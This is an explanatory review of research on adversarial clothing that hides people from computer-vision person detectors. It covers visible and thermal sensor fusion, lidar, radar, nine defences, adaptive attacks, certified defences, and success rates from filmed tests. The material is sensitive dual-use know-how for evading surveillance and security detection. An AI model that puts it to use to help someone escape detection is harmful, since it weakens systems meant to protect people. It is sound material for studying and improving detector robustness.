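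Coloured light produced the largest gap. The detector's average precision was 0.40 with the real lamp and about 64% lower, at 0.14, when a program imitated the lamp's effect as closely as possible. That figure comes from one kind of lighting, so it doesn't show how much of their effect patches generally lose outside a computer.

Neither study involved clothing or a live person. They show that a small, flat print can lose most of its effect, but a pattern covering the whole body gives the detector far less ordinary clothing to recognize. Filmed tests of such clothing have had much better results, at least when researchers count individual frames.

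### Thirty chances to be seen

Suppose a camera records 30 frames a second and a shirt hides its wearer from the detector in 90% of frames. If the result in each frame were independent of the others, the wearer would escape detection for a full second with a probability of 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If the detector always got the same result in all 30 frames, the probability would be 90%.

Real footage usually lies in between, because a detector that misses someone in one frame is likely to miss them in the next. If the wearer's pose and angle changed enough to matter only three times in that second, the 30 frames would behave roughly like three independent ones, and the wearer would escape 0.9³, or 73%, of the time. Turning around or walking under a lamp gives the detector more independent chances than standing still.

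The number of detections the system needs before it reacts also matters. If it requires at least five in 30 frames, the wearer escapes about 82% of the time even when the frames are independent. An intrusion alarm might respond to a single detection, but one is unlikely to be enough for a system that recognizes punches, because it has to follow an arm through several frames. Requiring more detections suppresses brief false alarms but gives a disguised person a better chance of escaping.

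### Clothes computed for a whole walk

Zhou, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion*, designed a shirt, trousers and hat to hide the wearer throughout a video. Their program makes a 3D man walk, simulates how his clothes swing and crease, and renders him from cameras well above. It then adjusts the clothes' pattern to lower YOLOv3's scores over the whole walk.

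The average of the detector's scores could be low even if the detector easily finds the man in a few frames. The program therefore gives each frame a weight proportional to e^(2*L*), where *L* is the detector's score for that frame. If three frames score 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the last gets 67% of the weight instead of a third, so the program focuses most on the frame in which the detector is most likely to find the wearer.

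The researchers had the clothes made and recorded 200 clips indoors and outdoors. They also tested versions without some parts of the method.

| Printed clothes | Frames missed | Clips with no detection |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 86.2% | 39.6% |
| Without the hat | 61.7% | 12.5% |
| Without optimizing over the sequence | 71.3% | 4.2% |
| Without simulating the cloth | 56.6% | 2.1% |

The third row shows that a single-frame figure can be misleading. Those clothes hid the wearer in 71% of frames, but throughout only about one clip in 24. With the full method, the wearer escaped detection throughout nearly 40% of clips. If the frames had been independent, that would have happened in only about 1% of clips, even if each clip had just 30 frames. The 40% rate is about what six independent frames would give. This comparison is rough because the count for whole clips uses a slightly stricter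 definition of a miss.

These results also quantify the sceptics' complaint. The detector missed the wearer in 94.7% of frames with rendered clothes and 86.2% with printed ones, but the share of clips in which it never detected the wearer fell from 73.6% to 39.6%. A small loss per frame from printing can therefore make the wearer much more likely to be detected at some point during a walk.

Weckert lists this research among his sources, but he trained his pattern with the AdvTexture system. In Zhou and colleagues' rendered tests, AdvTexture hid the wearer in 80.7% of frames and 36.8% of whole clips. Printed clothes would probably do worse, and a shirt alone covers less of the body.

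The high camera position may have inflated all of these figures. As the camera rose from 40 to 70 degrees above the horizontal, the success rate of the weakest pattern climbed from 7% to 53%. YOLOv3 probably has trouble with people seen from above whatever they wear, and the main comparisons include no one in ordinary clothes. The printed clothes also worked fairly well against other detectors, hiding the wearer from YOLOv8 in 84% of frames and from a transformer detector in 63%. These are averages over frames, so they don't show how often someone would get past either detector for a whole walk.

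### No published test on a working system

No one appears to have published an independent test of adversarial clothing against a commercial surveillance system in use. The reporters watched Weckert's own set-up, and Zhou and colleagues tested detectors that anyone can download. Weckert photographed and filmed the shirt at Kottbusser Tor, but his demonstrations use YOLO, not the police software.

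The Berlin police could easily run such a test. According to taz, when they presented the system in October, two actors staged a fight in a nearby street and the alarm sounded. The police could repeat the fight twenty times with one actor in Weckert's shirt and twenty times with him in an equally bright shirt with a random pattern, at several distances, and compare the number of alarms. Outsiders could stage the same fights, but they would not know when the alarm sounded.

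## Clothing that hides a person from thermal cameras too

Weckert's shirt and the laboratory patterns it is based on work against cameras that record visible light. A system that also has a thermal camera, which records heat, might still detect the wearer.

Everything warm gives off infrared radiation. The radiation from a human body is strongest at a wavelength of about 10 micrometres, nearly twenty times that of visible light. A thermal camera turns the strength of this radiation into a picture, so it works in complete darkness. Different parts of a printed pattern reflect different amounts of red, green and blue light, but the ink hardly changes how warm the cloth is. A green blob and a pink blob on the same shirt therefore look much the same in a thermal image.

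Thermal cameras can also miss people. *Revisiting Modality Imbalance In Multimodal Pedestrian Detection* (Das, Das and colleagues, 2023) shows a distant pedestrian who is easy to see in the colour image but not in the thermal one, because the background is about as warm as she is. Window glass can also hide a person from a thermal camera because it blocks body heat.

### Combining two cameras

In *Multispectral Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) measured how well colour and thermal cameras complement each other. They trained one Faster R-CNN on colour pictures and another on thermal pictures of the same streets, then tested both on scenes containing 2,757 people. The colour detector found more people by day (1,066 against 896), and the thermal detector found more at night (425 against 248). The last two rows of this table show what two simple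 rules for combining the detectors would achieve, calculated from the paper's counts.

| What triggers a report | People found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Colour detector alone | 1,314 (48%) | 1,514 |
| Thermal detector alone | 1,321 (48%) | 1,503 |
| Either detector | 1,711 (62%) | 2,672 |
| Both detectors together | 924 (34%) | 345 |

When a system uses both an ordinary and a thermal camera, a disguise has to fool both detectors if either one can trigger a report. Requiring both to agree produces far fewer false alarms, but it makes hiding easier than with the ordinary camera alone, because a disguise then only has to fool one of the two.

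Most sensor fusion systems, which combine data from several sensors, use a neural network that learns how much weight to give each camera. In early fusion, the network merges the two pictures, or the simple features from its first layers. In mid-fusion, it processes each picture separately for several layers, then merges the results. In late fusion, the system combines the scores from two detectors. Liu and colleagues got the best results with mid-fusion, which missed 37% of people, averaged over a range of thresholds, compared with about 40% for the other fusion designs and 48% for a single camera.

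Sensor fusion is meant to force an opponent to defeat several physical measurements at once, which requires sensors that measure different things. An event camera records only changes in brightness, but it still depends on visible light, as an ordinary camera does. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) reports that black-and-white patterned clothing evaded a detector that used an event camera.

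### Infrared patterns from 2021 and 2022

People can also make patterns out of heat. In 2021, a team led by Xiaopei Zhu fooled thermal detectors with a board of small light bulbs. *HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used plain warm and cool patches on the body, with their size, shape and position chosen by a program.

Zhu's team then moved on to clothing in *Infrared Invisible Clothing* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2022). A computed heat pattern lowered YOLOv3's average precision by 64.6%, compared with 28.3% for a random heat pattern and 22.8% for clothing that held in the wearer's heat. Insulation presumably leaves a cool figure that still has a person's outline, while a pattern breaks the figure up.

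*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) describes a later design that looks like ordinary clothing to the eye. It works less well at long distances, where the pattern blurs, and when much of the pattern is covered. A detector using an ordinary colour camera would still find the wearer.

### One garment with two patterns

*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, CVPR 2026) describes a shirt and trousers designed to fool both visible-light and thermal cameras from all sides. An earlier garment laid a heat pattern over a printed one, but the upper layer blocked 30% of the light and dulled the print. The new design puts the two patterns side by side, so each spot on the cloth targets only one type of camera.

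For each spot *i*, the program chooses a colour *c*ᵢ and a switch *p*ᵢ that is either 1 or 0. The two cameras then record

*p*ᵢ (*c*ᵢ, body heat) + (1 − *p*ᵢ) (fixed colour, altered heat).

With the switch at 1, the spot shows the chosen colour and the wearer's normal warmth. With the switch at 0, the spot changes the thermal image, but the program can't choose its colour and so can't also use it for the visible pattern.

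This makes the two patterns hard to compute together, because flipping a switch also removes a colour the program has already improved. At each step, Zhu and colleagues' program adjusts the switches in a new random set of places and the colours everywhere else. They also tried Gumbel-softmax, the technique used for the AdvCaT camouflage. The resulting pattern hid a computer-rendered person from a thermal YOLOv11 detector in 22.6% of cases, compared with 99.4% for their own method.

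The researchers attacked an early-fusion, a mid-fusion and a late-fusion detector, and a pair of YOLOv11 detectors that processed the colour and thermal images separately. In digital tests, the attack success rate (ASR) averaged 99.6%. They varied the distance from 2.5 to 20 metres in eight steps and the angle around the full circle in steps of 18 degrees, and found that the clothing worked throughout. The lowest average was 98.8%, so if it weighted all eight distances equally, the ASR was at least 90% at the worst distance. By the same reasoning, it was at least 76% at the worst angle.

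### The test with five volunteers

Zhu and colleagues had the clothes made and filmed five volunteers in groups of two to four, indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall. The cameras stood 2 to 15 metres away and covered all angles. The researchers took 5,220 pairs of pictures from 116 videos, at one pair per second. A person counted as detected if a box scored at least 0.6 and had an intersection over union (IoU) of at least 0.5.

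For comparison, volunteers also wore ordinary clothes or clothes with random visible and thermal patterns, or held an earlier patch designed to fool both cameras. The table shows the ASR for each.

| Worn or held | Early fusion | Mid-fusion | Late fusion | YOLOv11, colour | YOLOv11, thermal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothes | 15.2% | 19.6% | 15.3% | 9.4% | 11.6% |
| Random patterns | 15.6% | 21.5% | 15.3% | 8.8% | 9.7% |
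| Earlier patch | 33.4% | 33.3% | 27.6% | 21.0% | 22.2% |
| Computed clothes | 73.5% | 76.5% | 79.2% | 61.2% | 64.4% |

Ordinary and random clothes both average 14.2%, so wearing strange materials alone had no effect. The computed clothes average 71.0%, about 57 points higher, which is good evidence that the computed pattern caused the misses. The comparison with the earlier patch is less fair because that patch works only within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, a sixth of the circle the cameras covered.

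The fall from 99.6% in the digital tests to 71.0% on film is larger than it looks. In the digital tests, the detectors missed a person in plain clothes less than 1% of the time, so the pattern caused almost all the misses. The filmed rates are averages over all distances and angles, so they don't show how well the clothes worked at 15 metres.

The researchers report the colour and thermal results for the YOLOv11 pair separately, so the rate at which both detectors missed the same person at the same moment has to be estimated. If the two sets of results come from the same pictures, that rate is between 25.6% (if the misses overlap as little as possible) and 61.2% (if every colour miss is also a thermal miss). If the misses were independent, it would be 39%. A system that responded to either detector might therefore find the wearer more often than not. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance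 Systems* (2026), a survey, recommends testing combined sensors together for this kind of reason.

### Transfer to other fused detectors

Zhu and colleagues also tested each pattern on detectors they had not used to compute it. These ASRs come from digital tests.

| Pattern computed on | YOLOv11 pair | New early fusion | New mid-fusion | New late fusion | New independent pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
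| Early fusion | 1.0% | 95.4% | 67.8% | 96.2% | 48.6% |
| Mid-fusion | 0.4% | 92.4% | 64.4% | 92.1% | 70.6% |
| Late fusion | 0.8% | 91.2% | 71.2% | 97.0% | 91.8% |
| YOLOv11 pair | 98.4% | 87.0% | 42.0% | 78.6% | 70.4% |
| All four | 96.2% | 94.8% | 76.4% | 97.4% | 99.0% |

Patterns computed on a fused detector almost never fooled the independent YOLOv11 pair, but they fooled the other independent pair in 49% to 92% of cases. Using independent detectors is therefore not enough to guarantee safety, and something about YOLOv11 itself must matter too.

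The researchers recommend computing one pattern on all four designs. This combined pattern clearly helps against the YOLOv11 pair, which was one of the four. Against the new detectors, it improved on the late-fusion pattern by only 0.4 to 7.2 points, and the early-fusion pattern did slightly better against the new early-fusion detector. The physical tests are a better guide to what an intruder could expect, since even detectors the researchers had attacked directly detected people more often in the real clothes than in the rendered ones.

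### A shirt whose pattern appears on demand

*Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2025; also at CVPR 2026) introduces a T-shirt that looks plain black until the wearer warms it. A pattern meant to fool both ordinary and thermal cameras then appears within 50 seconds. The paper presents the shirt as privacy protection, though several of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, which also employs most of AdvTiles' designers.

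Long and colleagues report an attack success rate above 80% in real surroundings, including a street, a lift and a shopping centre. The shirt worked up to 30 metres away and at angles of up to 35 degrees. Beyond 30 metres, the visible pattern became too small and blurred to work, but the heat pattern remained effective.

The same person can be tested in the same shirt with the pattern off and on. In one example, the detectors' scores of 0.84 and 0.85 dropped below 0.4 once the pattern appeared. But the 80% figure is hard to reconcile with the digital tests, in which the visible pattern succeeded against people in the Inria photographs only 38% to 54% of the time. The researchers chose their ten best patterns for the physical tests, which may explain part of the gap. They don't report how many wearers or frames the 80% is based on. They also computed the colours and the heat pattern on separate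 detectors, so their result is weaker evidence about fused systems than Zhu and colleagues' is.

### People who give off no visible heat

A fused detector can also miss someone who isn't wearing any pattern. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Mode Multiplexer*, noticed that nearly everyone visible in the daytime colour images of the standard training datasets also shows up in the thermal images. They suspected that detectors had therefore learned to treat a lack of heat as proof that nobody was there.

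One test used 1,000 pairs of pictures of people whom the colour camera could see and the thermal camera could not. Most stood behind a window, and others wore heat-insulating clothes, such as firefighters' gear. One detector had an average precision of 84.7% on the ordinary test pictures from the collection it was trained on, but only 12.2% on these pairs. Four detectors trained on another collection scored between 3.6% and 37.0% on the same pairs. *MSCoTDet* (2024) argues that failures of this kind are common in real-world data.

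The proposed remedy estimates how much the thermal picture alone raises or lowers the score, and subtracts that amount from the total when the two cameras give conflicting results. This raised average precision on the new pictures from 21.7% to 70.4% without harming overall results on ordinary ones. After training on two other collections, the same method reached only 35.0% and 57.1%. A comparison with a detector that used only colour pictures would have shown whether adding the thermal camera made these people harder to find.

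### Lidar and radar

Lidar measures shape directly by sending out laser pulses and timing their echoes. A pulse that returns after 100 nanoseconds has hit something 15 metres away, and thousands of pulses in different directions trace the surfaces around the sensor. Radar uses radio waves and can also measure speed. Neither depends on the colours printed on a shirt, so many engineers expect them to protect a system whose camera has been fooled.

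Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, tested six detectors that combine cameras with lidar, altering only the camera images. A computed patch on the road cut one detector's average precision for pedestrians from 99.0% to 24.2% and another's from 98.9% to 33.7%, but had no effect on the other four. A patch on an object worked against all six, lowering the object's average score from 0.728 to 0.156.

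They then photographed three real pedestrians standing where people had stood in an existing driving recording, and combined the photographs with the recording's lidar data. A printed patch lowered the pedestrians' average score from 0.672 to 0.217. The lidar data still contained three human shapes, but the network had merged them with misleading features from the camera. The test was small, lidar never scanned the photographed pedestrians, and the results are scores rather than a miss rate. Still, the test shows that accurate data from one sensor doesn't guarantee a detection.

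An opponent can also attack lidar, which uses infrared laser light. A surface that absorbs this light reflects almost none of it back, whatever colour the surface looks. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) demonstrated this on objects. *OBJVanish* (2025) simulated hiding parts of people's bodies from six lidar detectors. Hiding the torso defeated the detectors in 80.4% of cases on average and hiding the head in 52.3%, so a garment covers the part that matters most for detection. A simulation can't show how well a real garment would hide a moving person.

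The evidence on radar is even less direct. The survey *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) reports that researchers have hidden targets from radar with passive tags that redirect its waves. One such method was designed against neural networks and may fail against radars that process echoes in other ways. Another method targets radar, lidar and cameras together. Neither result includes a success rate for hiding a walking person.

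*A Survey on Reconfigurable Intelligent Surfaces Towards Practical Deployments* (2025) recommends checking whether a target stays consistent over time, from different viewpoints and across sensors. A surveillance system could do this across sensors by alerting a guard when a person is detected by only one of its colour and thermal cameras. In Liu and colleagues' street pictures, there were 3,114 cases where just one of the two detectors reported a person, and a person was there in 787 of them. About three out of four such alerts would therefore have been false with those 2016 detectors.

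## One set of clothes against nine defences

Besides adding a second sensor, engineers can change the detector or clean up the pictures it receives to stop a computed pattern from working. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, tested nine such defences against one printed shirt and one pair of trousers. On film, the clothes hid their wearers from an undefended Faster R-CNN in 96.09% of frames. Depending on the defence added, they still did so in 64.84% to 98.44% of frames.

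### Four kinds of defence

Five of the nine defences clean the picture before the detector processes it. One of these, SAC (Segment and Complete), uses a separate network trained to outline patches. It extends each rough outline to a complete shape and removes that region from the picture. The detector then has to recognize the person from what is left.

Feature norm clipping (FNC) limits the numbers inside the detector rather than altering the picture. At each position in its internal map, a network stores a list of feature values, which tend to be unusually large where there is a patch. FNC calculates the norm of each list (the square root of the sum of the squares) and, if it exceeds a set limit, scales the values down until the norm equals that limit. For example, if a patch produces the values 6 and 8, their norm is 10. With a limit of 5, they become 3 and 4, so the patch has less influence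 on the layers that follow.

Adversarial training changes the detector itself. Engineers attack the detector while they train it, and adjust its weights until it gives the right answers anyway. They look for the weights θ that minimize

E[ max over δ of L(f_θ(*x* + δ), *y*) ].

Here *x* is a training picture, *y* its correct boxes, δ a change within some limit, and L the detector's error. The attacker chooses δ to maximize the error inside the brackets, and the engineers minimize the result. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector whose developers had trained it this way using only faint noise, which changed each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. They had not trained it on patches or clothing.

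The universal defensive frame (UDF) is a border added to every picture. Its developers compute the frame alongside an attacking patch so that the frame counteracts the patch's effect.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

A defence may stop existing patterns but fail against an adaptive attack, in which the attacker recomputes the pattern with the defence switched on.

Zhang and colleagues first tested square patches, made with the KU Leuven method, and found that beating FNC took both a larger patch and knowledge of the defence. At the usual patch size, the detector's average precision (AP) on the Inria photographs was 37.3% without FNC and over 53% with it, even when the researchers had computed the patch to beat FNC. Once the patch was one and a half times as wide, the version computed to beat FNC completely cancelled the defence's benefit, while patches computed without regard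 to FNC still left AP above 60%.

Few people could carry a board that size without attracting attention, but clothes can cover an even larger area. The researchers computed patterns for a shirt and trousers on a 3D model, as AdvCaT's designers had, but didn't require them to look like camouflage. They made one outfit to target the undefended detector, one for the adversarially trained detector, one for the detector with FNC, and a fourth, the joint set, to target all three.

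### A full turn in front of the camera

Two people, 178 and 188 centimetres tall, wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera. The researchers took evenly spaced frames from the film and counted a success whenever no "person" box had both a score above 0.5 and an intersection over union (IoU) with the wearer above 0.5. All the attack success rates (ASRs) in their results table are multiples of 1/128, so each probably comes from 128 frames, or 64 per wearer. The abstract's figure of 96.06% for the undefended detector is probably a misprint for 96.09%, which is 123 frames out of 128.

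| Defence | What it does | ASR, clothes made for the undefended detector | ASR, joint set |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Adversarial training | Trains the detector on faint noise | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| IDBD | Filters areas with irregular, sharply changing pixels | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| UDF | Adds a computed border | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| LGS | Suppresses areas where brightness changes sharply | 28.12% | 82.81% |
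| Jedi | Finds irregular areas and paints over them | 78.91% | 87.50% |
| APE | Limits feature values in suspicious areas | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| SAC | Outlines patches and removes them | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| NAPGuard | Finds patches with a trained patch detector | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| FNC | Limits large feature values everywhere | 95.31% | 98.44% |

Adversarial training shows most clearly why adaptive attacks matter. It looked like a near-complete solution against clothes made for the undefended detector, because the trained detector missed the wearer in only about 7 of 128 frames. It missed the wearer in about 83 frames with the joint set. Clothes computed against the adversarially trained detector alone raised that to 98 frames (76.56%), but they were weaker against the undefended detector and FNC, while the joint set worked on all three models.

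Attackers did not always need to know about the defence. Clothes made for the undefended detector got past FNC in 95.31% of frames, although FNC had withstood even large patches that were also computed without taking it into account.

The filmed results include no ordinary or randomly patterned clothes, but the 5.47% result partly makes up for that. The adversarially trained detector found the same two people in nearly every frame when they wore equally garish clothes, so neither the wearers nor the filming made detection unusually hard.

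The joint set also beat the seven defences that weren't used to compute it, so an intruder might not need to know which defence a system uses. But all nine defences protected a Faster R-CNN, and the researchers had used Faster R-CNN to compute the clothes. The results don't show how well the joint set would work against another defended detector, such as YOLO.

In frames taken from 4 metres directly in front, the attack success rate (ASR) was above 80% against every defence. Most defences did better from the side, where the camera captured less of the pattern. Averaged over all angles, the clothes became less effective with distance against every defence except adversarial training and Jedi. Distance probably didn't help the adversarially trained detector because it is poor at finding small objects. The ASR stayed above 20% for every defence at every distance tested.

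### Defences that hide people

Removing a suspicious region can also remove a person who isn't trying to hide. In the digital tests, Zhang and colleagues dressed the 3D figure in a harmless random texture. SAC cut Faster R-CNN's AP from 88.52% to 48.46%, and that of FCOS, a single-step detector, from 63.67% to 29.60%. SAC presumably misidentified the texture as a patch and erased much of the figure.

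The usual test of a defence's side effects would not have revealed this. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran several of the same defences on the ordinary Inria photographs. AP was 96.2% both without a defence and with SAC. The people in those pictures mostly wear everyday clothes, so SAC has little to erase, and the test can't measure how much worse it makes the detection of people in loud shirts.

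Other defences do worse on ordinary pictures. In the same comparison, Jedi lowered AP on the Inria photographs to 92.3% and the defensive frame lowered it to 69.1%. A security firm that installed the frame would lose more than a quarter of its detector's AP every day, even though intruders in patterned shirts would only appear occasionally.

Some defences made the disguise more effective. Clothes computed against the adversarially trained detector hid their wearers from the undefended detector in 67.97% of filmed frames. That rose to 78.91% with LGS and 83.59% with Jedi. Both methods alter areas they flag as suspicious, which may destroy detail the detector would have used to detect the wearer.

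On film, SAC made no difference to the ASR for any of the four outfits, and neither did NAPGuard. The most likely explanation is that neither method marked the printed clothes as a patch. SAC therefore seems to have missed the real disguise, although it erased a harmless texture on a rendered figure.

### A larger test with better results

Two months earlier, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) had reported much better results for defences in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They tested 11 defences against 94 patches, computed with 13 attack methods on 11 detectors, and pasted each patch into a thousand photographs. Without a defence, AP for people averaged 30.7%. The nine defences in the main comparison raised it to between 56.2% and 76.5%. The best was NutNet, which looks for areas that differ statistically from ordinary pictures. On Faster R-CNN, NAPGuard raised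 AP from 46.4% to 85.8%, though it made no difference against the filmed clothes.

The researchers also printed 30 of the patches and photographed them with a phone at distances of up to 9 metres, producing 540 frames. LGS and NAPGuard eliminated the printed patch in the examples the researchers show. The attacks weakened with distance, and AP rose from 60% at close range to 85% at 9 metres. The defences did worst when the patch was within about 30 degrees of facing the camera. PAD, one of the best methods in the digital tests, fell behind many others because it tended to mistake people for patches. It also needs about 30 seconds per picture, so it could not protect a live camera.

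The two studies overlap enough to suggest why their results differ. NAPGuard probably failed because of the pattern's size and coverage. A patch detector can look for the edges of a square patch against ordinary clothing, but an outfit patterned from neck to ankles has no obvious boundary to find. The attackers' knowledge of the defences can't explain the failure, because NAPGuard failed even against clothes computed without any defence in mind.

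The LGS results, however, suggest that success depended on what the attackers knew about defences. Clothes made for the undefended detector got past LGS in only 28.12% of frames, even though they covered the whole body. The joint set got past it in 82.81%. The researchers hadn't used LGS to compute the joint set, but a pattern made to fool two other defended models may have fewer of the sharp contrasts that LGS suppresses.

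Zheng and colleagues also tried adaptive patch attacks, which substantially bypassed the existing defences. They beat LGS by making the patch smoother, and SAC was easy to bypass. PAD held up fairly well, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of calculating gradients through the large, complicated model inside it. That difficulty may only slow attackers down, since they can still change a pattern by trial and error, as Weckert did, or compute it on a simpler copy of the system.

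Most defences improved AP only slightly against patches designed to resemble ordinary pictures, though these patches were weak to begin with, leaving AP above 70% with no defence. Retraining three of the defences on the new collection of patches helped, even against attacks that were not in the collection. Retraining SAC raised AP against the 2019 T-shirt pattern from 34.3% to 64.5%. However, the researchers applied that pattern to photographs and left tests with printed clothes for later work.

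### Training on patches and noise together

Adversarial training works best of the nine defences, but it was designed for faint noise, so the natural next step is to train on patches. Li and colleagues found that this alone does almost nothing against clothing. A Faster R-CNN trained on small patches had an average precision of 1.6% against AdvTexture and 0.8% against AdvCaT when they computed both patterns specifically to beat it.

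Larger training patches didn't solve the problem. In one comparison, doubling the patch's width cut AP against AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%. The researchers suspect that a large patch hides so much of the object that the detector has nothing left to learn from.

Their method, PBCAT (patch-based composite adversarial training), combines small patches with faint noise over the whole picture. For each labelled object, the program does the following:

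1. It chooses a random square inside the object's box and divides it into 64 smaller squares.
2. It calculates how strongly the pixels in each small square affect the detector's error, and keeps the 32 with the greatest effect.
3. It changes those 32 squares by up to 64/255 of the brightness range and every pixel in the picture by up to 4/255, in whichever direction increases the error.
4. It adjusts the detector's weights to reduce the error on the altered picture.

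About half of the objects get no patch, so the detector also learns from unpatched objects. The noise covers the whole picture without hiding anything, which prepares the detector for patterns that spread over a large area.

| Training (Faster R-CNN) | Ordinary Inria photographs | 2019 patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint noise only | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
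| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

These are AP figures, so higher is better for the defender. (Two other tables in the paper give 63.3% for PBCAT against AdvTexture.) All the attacks were adaptive, and PBCAT lowered AP on ordinary photographs by less than one point. PBCAT has by far the best result against clothing of the defences described so far, but its AP of about 60% is still well below the 92.5% it reached on the same kind of rendered scene without an attack.

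PBCAT's APs of 60.2% and 56.4% probably overstate how well it would withstand an attacker who doesn't care how the clothes look, because it was tested only against AdvTexture, which has to repeat, and AdvCaT, which has to look like camouflage. The detector trained on faint noise did much worse against a less restricted pattern. In Li and colleagues' tests, it had an AP of 30.5% against AdvTexture and 39.6% against AdvCaT. When Zhang and colleagues tested the same released model with their own clothing pattern, which could use any colours anywhere on the outfit, its AP fell to 5.97%.

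The results also vary between detectors. PBCAT reached 55.1% against AdvTexture on FCOS but only 16.8% on DN-DETR, a transformer detector. Li and colleagues left out the YOLO family because the method needs a network already adversarially trained on a large image dataset, and nobody had released one for YOLO. The method is therefore untested on most of the detectors that adversarial clothing is designed to fool.

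The video evidence is more limited. The PBCAT detector found people wearing AdvTexture and AdvCaT clothes in most frames of four videos that the clothes' designers supplied. The videos came from earlier attacks, so nobody had designed the clothes to defeat PBCAT. Zhang and colleagues' adversarially trained detector also did very well until it was tested on clothes designed to defeat it.

### Two results from 2026

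*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, April 2026) combines adversarial training with a new way of finding suspicious regions. The program uses the Haar wavelet to measure contrast at several scales. Two neighbouring pixels of brightness *a* and *b* give a detail value of (*b* − *a*)/√2, so 0.1 and 0.9 give 0.57, while 0.50 and 0.55 give 0.04. The program then merges neighbouring pixels and repeats the calculation on the smaller picture to measure contrast between larger areas.

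The defence blurs every area that exceeds a limit at any scale, then passes the picture to a detector that has undergone adversarial training. If an attacker uses strong contrasts, the pattern gets blurred; otherwise the attacker has to fool the detector with a fainter pattern. The paper reports a 21.73% improvement in AP over earlier defences against adaptive attacks, and covers full-body textures as well as patches.

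This method could also mistake a floral or striped shirt for an attack. The researchers found that computed patterns had much higher detail values than ordinary picture areas, but their sample of ordinary areas was 16 random pieces of Inria photographs. They acknowledge that the patterns on conspicuous T-shirts can overlap with those of an attack. The random texture that defeated SAC would be a good test of this method.

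The other 2026 result favours the attackers. Zhu and colleagues tried eight defences against their clothing, which is designed to evade visible and thermal cameras. The defences included adversarial training, JPEG compression, PAD, NAPGuard and Jedi, and the attack success rate was at least 70% against each of the eight. PBCAT and the wavelet method were not among them.

Xiaolin Hu of Tsinghua University co-authored AdvTexture, AdvCaT, the test of nine defences, PBCAT and the wavelet method. His group knows both sides of the problem well, but much of the evidence on defending against clothing comes from this one laboratory's attacks and tests.

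### What a mathematical guarantee covers

If the only evidence for a defence is that nobody has beaten it yet, an adaptive attack can still defeat it. Certified defences avoid this problem because they come with a proof that no patch of a given size can succeed on a particular picture. *DetectorGuard* (2021) was the first certified defence against patches that hide objects. It guarantees that the system either detects the object or raises an alert.

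*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) removed the need for an alert. It draws 30 horizontal and 30 vertical lines across the picture. For each line, it blacks out each side in turn and runs an ordinary detector on the rest. That makes 120 partial pictures in addition to the original. If someone has a patch on the chest, blacking out everything above a horizontal line at the waist leaves the legs but none of the patch. If the detector finds a person in that partial picture, nothing printed on the patch could have prevented it.

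The same person will usually appear in many partial pictures, so the program has to delete duplicate boxes without letting an attacker use the deletions to hide someone. It deletes a box from a partial picture only if a box from the full picture covers more than 60% of it. Suppose the person's true box covers 16,000 pixels and the detector finds the legs in a 6,000-pixel box inside it. The attacker can get the leg box deleted only by creating another "person" box that covers more than 3,600 of those pixels. That box would also cover more than 22.5% of the person's true box (3,600/16,000), so the system would still report someone there.

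The guarantee is only that the detector will produce a correctly labelled box covering at least some part of the object, however small. Xiang and colleagues' main tests assume a single patch covering 1% of the picture. When the attacker could put the patch anywhere on the object, the defence guaranteed detection of only 18.0% of objects in VOC, a collection with 20 categories, and 15.5% in COCO. For patches well away from the object, the figures rose to 58.9% and 41.5%. These results cover all kinds of objects, not just people.

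Checking the guarantee also requires the object's true box, so the researchers could do it only on labelled test pictures. An operator can run the same program on a live camera but can't tell whether the guarantee covers the person in view.

The method lowered AP by only about one point on ordinary pictures. Its main drawback is the amount of computing it needs, because it runs the detector 121 times on each picture. The researchers estimate that it could handle 25 pictures a second with eight graphics processors and some further optimization.

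Certified methods did worse against actual patches than the best uncertified ones. Zheng and colleagues measured an AP of 69.2% for ObjectSeeker on YOLOv3 with one patch in the picture, compared with 87.4% for NutNet and 32.2% with no defence. Certified methods are still useful because their proofs cover patches that nobody has invented yet. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) extended these guarantees to pictures that a model had labelled wrongly even before an attack, which earlier methods could not certify.

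Clothing far exceeds these limits. In a picture 416 pixels square, 1% is a square about 42 pixels wide. A person 200 pixels tall and 80 wide fills a box of 16,000 pixels, and if a shirt and trousers cover half of that box, the pattern takes up 4.6% of the picture. A partial picture without any of the pattern would show little more than the wearer's head or shoes, and the detector would have to recognize a person from those.

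## Reflective jackets and automatic braking

People wear reflective clothing at night to help drivers see them. When researchers tested three cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB), two hit a dummy wearing reflective strips without slowing down. The strips were not designed to fool a detector, and road workers and ambulance crews wear similar ones for protection.

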